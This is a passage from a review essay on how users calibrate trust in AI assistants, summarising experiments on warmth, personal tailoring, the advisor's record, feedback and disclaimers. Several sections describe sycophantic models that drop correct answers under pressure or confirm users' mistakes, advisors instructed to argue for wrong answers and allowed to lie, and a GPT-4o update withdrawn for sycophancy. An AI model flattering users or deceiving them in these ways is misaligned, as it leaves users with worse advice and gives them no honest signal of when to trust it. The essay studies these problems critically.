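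In 40% of cases, participants chose the advisor that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. They chose the advisor that matched both their values and the favoured option in 31% of cases, and the one that matched only the option in 29%. This is weaker evidence that people choose advisors by shared reasoning than it appears, because when two advisors recommended the same option, participants showed no detectable preference for the one whose reasons matched their values.

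The researchers suggest that people may like to hear an alternative argued from values they hold. But many participants may simply have preferred the other option. The researchers inferred each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire, and someone who values friendship may still want to stay at home. They had also written replies that recommended the other option for reasons the participant did not share. Showing these would have helped to separate the two explanations, but each participant saw only three of the four replies.

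Participants were also more willing to consult an advisor than to let it act for them. When they considered new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates, they turned down all three advisors 12% of the time if the advisor would only be consulted and 38% of the time if it would act for them. Their earlier preference for the advisor that disagreed with them also disappeared. The choices were hypothetical, but it makes sense to demand more of an assistant that acts alone, since nobody can overrule it.

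If a question has no right answer, calibration could mean that people's trust depends on the quality of the argument, since it can't mean that they follow right advice more often than wrong advice. Park and colleagues measured this by planting flaws and checking whether trust fell. An invented detail lowered trust by about one point out of 7, much more than an omission did. Trust also correlated strongly with whether people agreed with the verdict (0.82), so a good argument for an unwelcome conclusion might get less trust than it deserves.

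Calibration could also mean giving little weight to advice that would change if the user reworded the question. If an assistant supports the promotion when the parent asks "Should I take it?" and opposes it when she asks "Should I turn it down?", its advice reflects her wording more than her situation. Shared values don't prevent this. For every dilemma in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, GPT-5.5 wrote a case for each option from each of the two competing values, so an advisor that appealed to what a participant cared about most could have argued for either choice. Srinivasan and Thomason have tested showing users reasons against an assistant's answer when the users' trust is high. The parent can do something similar by asking for the opposite case, argued from the same values, before deciding how much weight to give the first.

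## Warmth, human-likeness and personal tailoring

A chatbot's reply can praise the user's question, offer sympathy, mention their job and agree with what they already think. Designers have good reasons for some of this, since a frightened person may find a kind answer easier to take in. But a false answer can sound as kind as a true one, so a user who trusts kinder answers more is relying on a cue that doesn't indicate accuracy.

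### Cues that carry no information about accuracy

If an assistant opens right and wrong answers with a friendly greeting equally often, the greeting doesn't help users tell which answers are right. A confident or tentative tone could in principle differ between right and wrong answers, but designers usually apply warmth to both. If warmth makes people readier to follow advice, they will follow more right and more wrong advice, which lowers their criterion for accepting it without improving their discrimination between the two.

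Agreement is more complicated, because agreement from an independent advisor is good evidence that the user is right. Suppose a user is right on 60% of two-option questions and an assistant is right on 80%, with unrelated errors. When the two agree, they are right about 86% of the time. If the assistant switches to the user's answer in half of the cases where it would have disagreed, shared answers are right only 69% of the time. If it always switches, they are right 60% of the time, the same as the user alone, so the assistant's agreement gives the user no information.

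Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy sycophancy. If the woman with the headache writes "Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, isn't it?", a yes from a sycophantic chatbot mostly reflects her own guess.

### Friendly and conversational answers

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes people believe false information. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person chose one prompt from a list and received a false reply, and the replies varied in how conversational they were. According to McVerry, one reply claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more credible when the reply was more conversational.

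Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weakening of the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanistic and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. In an earlier conference abstract on the experiment, they instead attributed it to a sense of social presence created by the conversational style. Both explanations could be true, but the effect on trust seems better established than the reason for it. If the first is right, people gave up a largely irrelevant doubt, since a machine's ability to detect emotions has little bearing on whether ginger treats cancer.

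The experiment also compared no prompt with three prompts to check the replies: a small warning icon, an optional button and a button that people had to click to proceed. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those offered the optional button clicked it, and they may have been more doubtful to begin with, though the compulsory button avoids that problem. A bigger limit is that every reply was false, so the experiment can't show whether people got better at telling true replies from false ones or became more suspicious of all replies.

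Yazan and colleagues' experiment on checking included both right and wrong answers and compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one. The warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to continue the conversation. The researchers had it rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers to keep the facts the same. After adjustment for differences between people and questions, participants with the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of choosing its answer when that answer was wrong, compared with participants with the neutral one.

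Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. But warmth raised the odds of choosing the chatbot's answer by almost the same factor when the answer was right (1.9) as when it was wrong. The increase was statistically significant for wrong answers and narrowly missed significance for right ones, which is very weak evidence that the two effects differ. The simpler reading is that warmth made people more willing to agree with the chatbot in general. It made no detectable difference to their overall accuracy or to how often they checked.

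A chatbot's manner might also affect whether people open its sources. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, expected a friendly chatbot to seem less certain than a scientific-sounding one, so that people would check it more. They gave 57 people a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health. The friendly version described filtered coffee as less likely to "mess up your cholesterol levels", while the scientific version called it "less atherogenic". One of the three replies contained an error that participants could have found by reading the linked pages.

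Trust, agreement with the chatbot and accuracy did not differ detectably between the versions. People loaded source pages more often with the friendly version, but 38 of the 57 opened no links and four loaded pages more than 20 times. Degachi and colleagues used a statistical method designed for counts whose variance is close to their mean. The raw variance was about 16 times the mean, so a few heavy clickers could have produced this difference in page loads.

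The pattern also reversed among people with low health literacy, who clicked more in the scientific version, perhaps because they found it hard to follow. Some participants said the links increased their trust even though they had not opened them, so an unopened link can affect trust much as a friendly greeting does.

### Answers tailored to the user

Some tailoring makes advice more accurate. If a chatbot has stored that a woman takes warfarin, it can give her a better answer about ibuprofen. Comparing her blood to a garden hose because it has stored that she likes gardening may make the answer easier to follow, but doesn't make it more likely to be right.

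Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested this second kind of tailoring together with warmth. Their 407 UK participants read about an invented city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended a budget to cover the project's risks, which would leave less money for other services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

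All four versions of the assistant used the same arguments. The warm versions added greetings, praise and emojis. The tailored ones explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

The neutral, untailored assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, while the version with both was roughly as persuasive as the neutral one. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed trust or decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it.

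The 7-point differences deserve some caution because they were smaller than the effects the sample could reliably detect, and they stopped being significant when the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the answers. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that the analogies weakened the arguments, but they tested neither idea. The study shows much more clearly that a plain assistant could turn most approvers against the experts without any tailoring.

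Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice. They may have overrated their ability to judge its arguments, or followed its advice without thinking highly of it. A trust questionnaire alone would have made them look like the more cautious users.

The studies of political persuasion that Yazan and colleagues review also have mixed results. In one study, a version of GPT-4 that tailored its arguments was more persuasive than humans were. In another, with 77,000 participants, tailoring was ineffective. Lin and colleagues first found that tailoring was the most effective strategy in their experiments, but when they added a comparison group without it, they found no significant difference. Without such a group, researchers can easily credit tailoring with an effect that the arguments would have had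 anyway.

### Agreement and flattery

People tend to trust a model more when it agrees with them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) compared how people rated models that did or did not share their opinions or personality. Participants rated models that shared their opinions as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, while a matching personality mattered less. The correlations between opinion alignment and trust were modest, at 0.24 to 0.29 in magnitude.

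In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues studied advice about conflicts between people. Participants who received sycophantic responses trusted the model's ability and morality more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. But they also became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, so the advice they trusted more may well have been worse for them.

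In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that agreeing with users raised trust in an assistant with a neutral manner but lowered it in one that also paid compliments. The combination of agreement and compliments seemed less authentic. The flood experiment found roughly the opposite, with two cues together working better than either alone, but tailoring an analogy to someone's hobby is quite different from agreeing with their opinion.

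In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared users' ratings of an assistant with its test results. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and measured its accuracy on neutral questions. On a separate set of questions, a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer. They also gave it opposing accounts of the same personal conflicts and counted how often it told both sides they were not at fault.

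| Instructions to the assistant | Right on neutral questions | Right after repeated pressure | Excused both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The instructions hardly affected the model's knowledge, but they greatly affected whether it kept a correct answer under pressure. The strongly sycophantic version nearly always changed its answer when challenged, so a user who argued with it to test an answer would learn very little.

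Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the four versions. They rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the version without instructions. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The two sycophantic versions did not score detectably higher than the uninstructed one, which already agreed with users often.

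These ratings do not show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, because the policy questions had no right answers and participants could not see that one version was more reliable. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, not just its readiness to agree. Participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its disagreement, even though Naveed and Fain had told it to stay respectful.

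Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. One chatbot was sycophantic and confirmed the student's mistaken ideas about what was wrong, while the other corrected them. The students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. They failed to notice the difference between the chatbots, even though errors had visible consequences in the experiment.

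The students relied on the two chatbots to a similar extent, but they spent 47% of their working time over-relying on the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the non-sycophantic one. They rated both as equally reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. Here sycophancy damaged calibration by making the advice less accurate while trust stayed the same.

The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Bo and colleagues asked students to write down their theories before chatting, which gave the sycophantic chatbot something to agree with. A second model, which had the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. An ordinary assistant would sometimes miss the mistake even if it were designed to point mistakes out.

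### Training a model to be warm

Most experiments on warmth kept the facts the same and changed only the style, but training a model to be warmer may change both. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used instructions to rewrite replies with sympathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings while preserving every factual detail. Training for warmth still made models less accurate and more sycophantic.

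If this holds for commercial assistants, warmth is some evidence of lower accuracy, and a user choosing between two otherwise similar assistants would have reason to trust the warmer one slightly less. People may instead trust it more. Yazan's team cites a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which users put more trust in an extroverted financial advisor built on a language model, although its guidance was objectively worse.

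Training on user ratings can make the problem worse, as it can with refusals. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. Bo and colleagues recount that the company traced the sycophancy to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | What varied | Trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
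| Liao and Sundar, health claims | Conversational style | Higher with a more conversational style | No decision to make |
| Yazan and colleagues, quiz | Warmth | Not compared | More agreement, significant only for wrong answers |
| Degachi and colleagues, coffee | Friendly or scientific manner | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Warmth and tailoring | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
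| Naveed and Fain, policy | Accuracy or agreement first | Lower for accuracy-first than for no instructions | Opinions changed equally often |
| Bo and colleagues, debugging | Correcting or confirming mistakes | Equal reliability ratings | Similar amount, but more on wrong advice |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. A rating can pick up a small change in attitude, but the same change would alter a yes-or-no decision only for people who were already nearly undecided. In the flood experiment, a confidence shift of 7 points out of 100 may have been too small to change many votes.

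Neither null result contradicts the quiz, partly because both experiments had too few participants to rule out a real effect. If Degachi's participants were evenly divided, about 28 people saw each version, and each person got one wrong reply. The experiment could therefore reliably detect only a difference of roughly 35 percentage points or more in how often people followed wrong advice. The flood experiment was much larger, but only about 290 people had approved the budget at first, so it could easily have missed a ten-point effect of warmth on their decisions.

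The contrast between versions was also often weak, because the neutral versions already seemed friendly. In the quiz, participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one's at only 5.66. The neutral chatbot in the flood experiment scored 4.49, also above the midpoint. Naveed and Fain's results are consistent with this: making the assistant more sycophantic than its default did not increase trust, but making it less sycophantic reduced trust. Researchers who only add warmth to a modern chatbot may therefore find little effect, even if its existing warmth matters a great deal.

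Prior knowledge determines which cues can work. For example, an assistant can agree with a user only if she already has a view. Participants in the flood experiment had no prior opinion of the invented city, and the assistant did not know how they had voted. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about users who arrive with a firm belief and want support for it. Bo's students, by contrast, had stated their theories before they asked for help.

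The tasks also differed in how much participants had to lose. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, warmth seemed to matter mainly when people were uncertain. The team suggests that uncertainty had little effect in the flood experiment because a bad decision had no personal consequences. Nobody has tested this directly. If it is right, the woman with the headache would be more open to a warm manner than the flood participants were, since she is uncertain and the answer matters to her.

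Only the quiz and the coffee experiment could show whether a chatbot's manner affects how well people tell good advice from bad, and the coffee experiment was too small to support firm conclusions. In the quiz, warmth increased people's agreement with right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

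## Whether users learn from an assistant's record

A user who can't judge an answer from its wording or tone might still judge it by how often the assistant has been right before. That record shows how far to trust the assistant overall, but not which new answers are wrong, unless the errors follow a pattern the user can learn. The record is useless to someone who never finds out which earlier answers were right.

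### Five conversations with the same advisor

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues, reports four experiments on how people respond to an advisor's record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Students got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor in a chat window, answering each one again afterwards. The advisor was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 or GPT-5) that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie.

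The advisor built a record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. It agreed with the participant's initial answer on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two. On the fifth question it always disagreed. Some participants were told the right answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback). The table shows how often participants switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth question.

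| Experiment and advice | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: One-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
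| 4: Human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The rates are lower in the third experiment because its fifth question was the one the student had answered most confidently and correctly, so the advisor was always wrong. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about, and the advisor was right for about half of the participants.

With feedback, students followed an advisor with a good record far more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. Students switched 89% of the time right after hearing four false arguments in a row, and 90% of the time after four true ones. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern, so a difference between the groups of students can't explain it. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

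The hints stated an answer without arguing for it. They persuaded far fewer students than conversations did, but when students received feedback, the advisor's record also affected how often they followed the hints. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that students learned how good a clue the advisor's answer was, much as they would with any other clue. There was little sign that the conversations built a special kind of trust.

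The first three experiments used psychology undergraduates at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth recruited adults online, with an average age of 37, and some of them played the advisor. Across the five questions, participants ended up with the AI advisor's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's answer 65% of the time. The AI already had this advantage on the first question, before either kind of advisor had a record.

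A good record also helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisors. One possible reason is that the human advisors often couldn't explain the right answer the researchers had assigned them. When arguing for a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. A participant might then learn that a human advisor had been right but still think poorly of the reasoning.

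### Learning about the advisor and learning about the answer

In the third experiment, 67% of students who had a good advisor and received feedback gave up a right answer for a wrong one, compared with 38% of those who had the same advisor but no feedback. Feedback made students more likely to follow a good advisor's first mistake, although it did protect them from a bad advisor.

Those students had good reason to switch to the advisor's answers. They had learned from feedback that two of their own four answers were wrong, although they had been confident of all four, and that the advisor had been right every time. From this they could learn how readily to accept this advisor's answers, which affects the criterion, but not how to discriminate between its right and wrong answers.

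In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave did find that people were better at telling an AI assistant's right answers from its wrong ones when they received both feedback and payment. Participants solved puzzles in which a tempting first answer is wrong, and could consult an assistant that gave the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. Half of the participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right.

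Among participants who consulted the assistant, payment and feedback raised the share of wrong answers they rejected from 20% to 42%, and the share of right answers they followed from 88% to 92%. Their d′, a signal detection measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2.

The assistant's record can't explain this improvement, because the researchers chose at random which puzzles it would get wrong. Participants could have learned that it was often wrong, but not which puzzles it would get wrong. A better explanation is that they thought harder about the puzzles. On a puzzle without AI help, 64% of those with payment and feedback were right, compared with 42% of the others, so they were better able to recognise a wrong answer. The study can't separate the effects of payment and feedback. Even with both, participants followed 58% of the wrong answers.

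People relied on the AI heavily from the start in experiments by Jones and colleagues, who had expected them to begin cautiously and gain trust as the AI proved reliable. The researchers conclude that trust is lost rather than gained. In the fourth experiment, when participants disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 83% of the time on the first question and 90% of the time on the fifth, after it had answered the first four correctly. This increase could be due to chance.

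That comparison understates the effect of a good record, because the AI was right more often on the first question than on the fifth. A fairer baseline is the 74% who switched on the first question in the group whose AI would be right half the time. From that baseline, the rate rose to 90% after a perfect record and fell to 55% after a mixed one. So a good record probably increases reliance, though there isn't much room for an increase.

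Participants' opinions of the advisor sometimes changed more than their behaviour. In the first experiment, students who had received feedback rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still switched to its answer on the fifth question. In Holland's experiment with coloured squares, however, behaviour changed more than trust. One difference is that Jones's students were unsure of their own answer to the last question, and the advisor had an argument for its answer. Users with a low opinion of an advisor may still be persuaded by a good argument on a subject they don't understand.

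### Noticing errors without feedback

Some earlier experiments found that people could learn without feedback how good an advisor was. Jones and colleagues discuss one from 2000, by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which participants guessed the dates of historical events. Almost anyone could tell that an advisor who dated the American constitution to 1450 was ignorant. Advice on a two-option question gives no such clue, because a wrong answer is just the other option.

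Users who get no feedback can also roughly judge an assistant by how often it agrees with them. If a user is right on 70% of two-option questions, an assistant that is always right will agree with her 70% of the time, and one that is always wrong will agree 30% of the time. She could learn to prefer the first without being told which answers were correct. Pescetelli and Yeung found in 2021 that people do learn from agreement in this way.

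Jones and colleagues removed this clue by making every advisor agree with the student on exactly two of the first four questions. The students could hardly have used it anyway, because their own answers were mostly guesses. The evidence that users fail to learn without feedback is therefore strongest for subjects they know very little about, which are also the subjects people have most reason to ask about. A sycophantic assistant would make the clue useless even to a knowledgeable user.

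People showed some ability to detect false arguments. An advisor persuaded more of them when it argued for the right answer, an effect Jones and colleagues call a truth advantage. They tested for it in all four experiments, using only questions on which the advisor's record couldn't affect the comparison. When the AI disagreed with participants, it persuaded 81% of them if it was right and 71% if it was wrong.

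Nearly all of that gap came from people who were confident in their first answer. The gap was about 1 percentage point among those who were 50% sure and about 17 points among those who were 90% sure. Confidence mostly helped people who were already right, by making them harder to talk out of their answer. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, because 45% of the answers participants had given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

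The truth advantage also seemed to depend on conversation. In the third experiment, students without feedback followed the AI in 81% of disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. One-line hints produced no such difference. Having to defend a false claim may expose its weaknesses. The AI admitted that the student was right in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, but it abandoned a true answer only once in 1,467 conversations.

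These admissions explain part of the advantage, but users can't rely on them. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, never gave up in 702 conversations. On the fifth question, people followed GPT-5 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They followed human advisors 65% of the time when the advisors were right and 33% when they were wrong.

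Students who had resisted several false arguments did not become warier of the advisor. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Someone who disagrees with a chatbot about physics may well be unsure which of them is wrong.

Prior knowledge can make up for some of the missing feedback. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) tested an intelligent system other than a chatbot and found that early errors or successes affected later trust only among people who knew the subject. Novices could not tell an error from a success. Yet in Jones's experiments, students who enjoyed thinking hard resisted persuasion better, while those who claimed more knowledge of physics, logic or probability did not.

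### When an answer is always available

A user who lacks both knowledge and feedback can still say "I don't know", but AI advice makes people much less likely to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about films and could leave any unanswered. Some could ask an AI for advice, and in the last experiment the advice appeared automatically.

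The researchers chose small visual details that people rarely write about, such as the vehicle a character drives or the colour of a cartoon turtle. A model trained mostly on text is likely to invent such details, and the one they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. (Newer models such as GPT-5.5 got several of the questions right, but in all except the first experiment participants saw recorded answers from Step 3.5 Flash.)

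In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. Across the three later experiments, among participants who earned nothing for accuracy, the share of right answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. In one of these experiments, participants' average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. The wrong advice had replaced right answers people would otherwise have given, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

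Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for "I don't know". These stakes made people with access to AI consult it less and get more answers right. But in the experiment that reminded them of the stakes before every question, they still answered "I don't know" only 8% of the time, compared with 41% among people without AI. Under these stakes, they would have lost about 36 cents each on average, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

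Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. This is true of the result, but it is less clear that the participants chose badly, since they had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Asking a chatbot was reasonable if, in their experience, chatbots had usually been right about films. The same willingness to rely on the AI would have raised their accuracy if the advice had been good, but the researchers did not test advice that is usually right. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure have less reason to check.

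### Why everyday use teaches so little

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells users the right answer after each conversation. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may arrive much later. They can also have several causes, so a man who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the chatbot's changes to his application were to blame. If he asks whether he was wrong in a quarrel with his brother, he may never learn for certain whether the chatbot's answer was right.

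Even a quick result can contain very little information. Suppose a chatbot is right about drug combinations 80% of the time, and a combination it wrongly approves causes noticeable bleeding one time in 50. If the woman with the headache takes the ibuprofen and nothing happens, the probability that the advice was right rises from 80% to only 80.3%, though she will probably feel that it has risen much more.

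Even reliable feedback on a few answers leaves a lot of uncertainty. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a user who verifies 20 answers still has a 36% chance of finding no errors. With an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time, that chance is 82%. Checking 20 answers would usually reveal an assistant that is wrong 20% of the time, but would often fail to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 1% error rate. Feedback is also one-sided, because a user who rejects advice may never learn that it was right.

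An assistant's record in one subject may then mislead the user about its reliability in another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studies the "human generalization function", meaning how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on others. The researchers showed people a model's response to one question and asked whether it changed their beliefs about how the model would answer another. They argue that a model can outperform a rival on every question and still be less useful if its successes lead people to ask it things it can't answer.

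Suppose one assistant correctly answers 95% of questions about letter writing and 70% of questions about drugs, and another correctly answers 80% and 60%. A user impressed by the first assistant's help with letters asks it about ibuprofen and has a 70% chance of getting a right answer, while a user disappointed by the second calls a pharmacist, who is right 95% of the time. The weaker assistant led to the better decision because its record on letters made the user cautious about asking it about drugs.

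### Trust after an error

When people discover an error, they may become too cautious. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), a study of prediction tasks without a chatbot, found that feedback generally increased trust and accuracy as people saw the AI perform well. But when following the AI made people's predictions worse, they trusted it less on the next task, and their next predictions tended to be worse too. A single error is weak evidence against an assistant that is usually right, so a large drop in trust can harm the user more than the error did.

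*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that confident errors damaged users' later trust more than correct answers given with low confidence did. That reaction is partly justified, because a confident error is a reason to doubt both the assistant's knowledge and its stated confidence.

An assistant can try to regain trust after an error by correcting itself. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false claim about nutrition or sleep, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the session, participants saw a correction from Drew, a web page or an expert bot called Dr. Kerry. All three sources corrected the false belief about equally well. Participants then rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 if it had corrected itself, 4.76 if the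 web page had corrected it and 4.79 if Dr. Kerry had.

Sen and Lee found that people thought better of a bot that corrected itself than of one that left the correction to somebody else. Their conclusion that self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged goes further than the evidence. They measured trust only at the end and had no group in which Drew made no error, so they can't show that trust returned to its earlier level.

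Whether an assistant deserves that extra trust depends on how many of its errors it corrects. If it catches most of them, users have reason to trust its uncorrected answers, because those answers are more reliable. One correction shows only that it caught one error. Sen and Lee also cite a study by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people judged bots that corrected their own mistakes to be more capable than bots that made none, so the corrections did more than restore lost trust.

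Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In the research on robots that Sen and Lee review, apologies, denials, explanations and promises did not fully restore trust after several errors, but evidence that the system had improved raised it above its original level. This is encouraging for calibration, because improvement is a better reason for trust than an apology. However, chatbot users rarely see such evidence for themselves.

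Very little research follows chatbot users for long enough to show how trust recovers in ordinary life. Jones's participants had all five conversations in one session, and the conversations in the first experiment averaged just over a minute. Ryser and colleagues surveyed their participants only once and say longitudinal studies are needed to show how trust changes with repeated use and software updates. Baldinger's trading records come from real use of an assistant, but they don't show whether investors became better at spotting bad answers.

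A long study would also need to score the assistant's accuracy, because a change in trust alone doesn't show that anyone has learned. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) found that lay users' trust in an AI system that explained its output fell over 15 cases. The researchers tried to relate these changes in trust to how trustworthy the system was but could not get a reliable estimate. Users may have been learning from its mistakes or just becoming more suspicious.

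## Warnings, pauses, training and second opinions

Since users rarely find out which answers were wrong, designers have tried adding aids to answers, such as a standing disclaimer, a compulsory pause or a second opinion from other models. Others have tried training users beforehand. The aids differ in how much they tell users about the particular answer they are reading. A disclaimer under every reply can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only by prompting them to use knowledge they already have.

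### Disclaimers

In their experiment on highlighted words, Bo and colleagues also tested a disclaimer and a third aid. Each of the 400 participants answered two law-school questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, and saw advice from GPT-4o after their first answers. One group saw the advice alone, another saw it with a reminder to "verify this information", and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. The fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

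The table shows how often participants followed helpful and harmful advice. For the beans, any movement towards the suggested number counts as following.

| Version | Law-school questions: helpful | Law-school questions: harmful | Beans: helpful | Beans: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
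| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the law-school questions, the disclaimer reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. The over-reliance and under-reliance rates imply a d′ of about 0.70 with the disclaimer and 0.26 without it. The disclaimer was the only aid that significantly improved the ratio of helpful to harmful advice followed, and only on this task. With the disclaimer, people who followed advice also gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

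This is a surprisingly good result for a disclaimer that was the same under every answer, and there are reasons to doubt it would hold elsewhere. It rests on two questions and is one significant result among many comparisons. If the disclaimer had made people think harder, they would probably have taken longer, but they took about as long as the group given plain advice.

Leaving out the final answer slowed people down. In the bean task, where they had to finish a calculation, it made them ignore both helpful and harmful advice. On the law-school questions, it reduced over-reliance by 19 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 8, though the increase could be due to chance. If those changes held for an assistant whose advice was helpful in 90 out of 100 disagreements, users would follow about two fewer harmful suggestions and about seven fewer helpful ones.

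An earlier classroom experiment, *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, also found a possible benefit from disclaimers. Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students on a university database course a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment. The tutor often misled them on the first question, partly because it tended to agree when they asked whether an option was correct. Students lost an average of 0.05 marks out of 1 after using the tutor with disclaimers and 0.14 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Since the advice was mostly bad, the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer would also have put students off good advice. The researchers also think the effect may wear off as users stop noticing a warning they see every time.

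In medicine, the evidence is harder to interpret. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Seven replies had a disclaimer. The share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across those seven, and from 41% to 88% across the other eight. (The 41% is doubtful, because the paper also reports that no more than 21% were neutral and 16% disagreed about any reply without a disclaimer.)

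The content of the replies may explain much of this variation. Among the replies with disclaimers, people were most likely to want a second opinion on a reply that called heartburn "never dangerous", which 77% had already judged inaccurate. They were least likely to want a second opinion on sound advice about a rash.

Denecke and Gabarron's survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer because it didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently. The disclaimers were also worded differently, everyone read the replies in the same order, and participants reported only what they thought they would do. Denecke and Gabarron, not clinicians, decided which replies were accurate. The mixed results are a reason not to depend on disclaimers, but they don't prove that disclaimers fail.

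### Pauses and forced thinking

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the person thinks about it more carefully. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with an AI aid. Participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The researchers compared these designs with two that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

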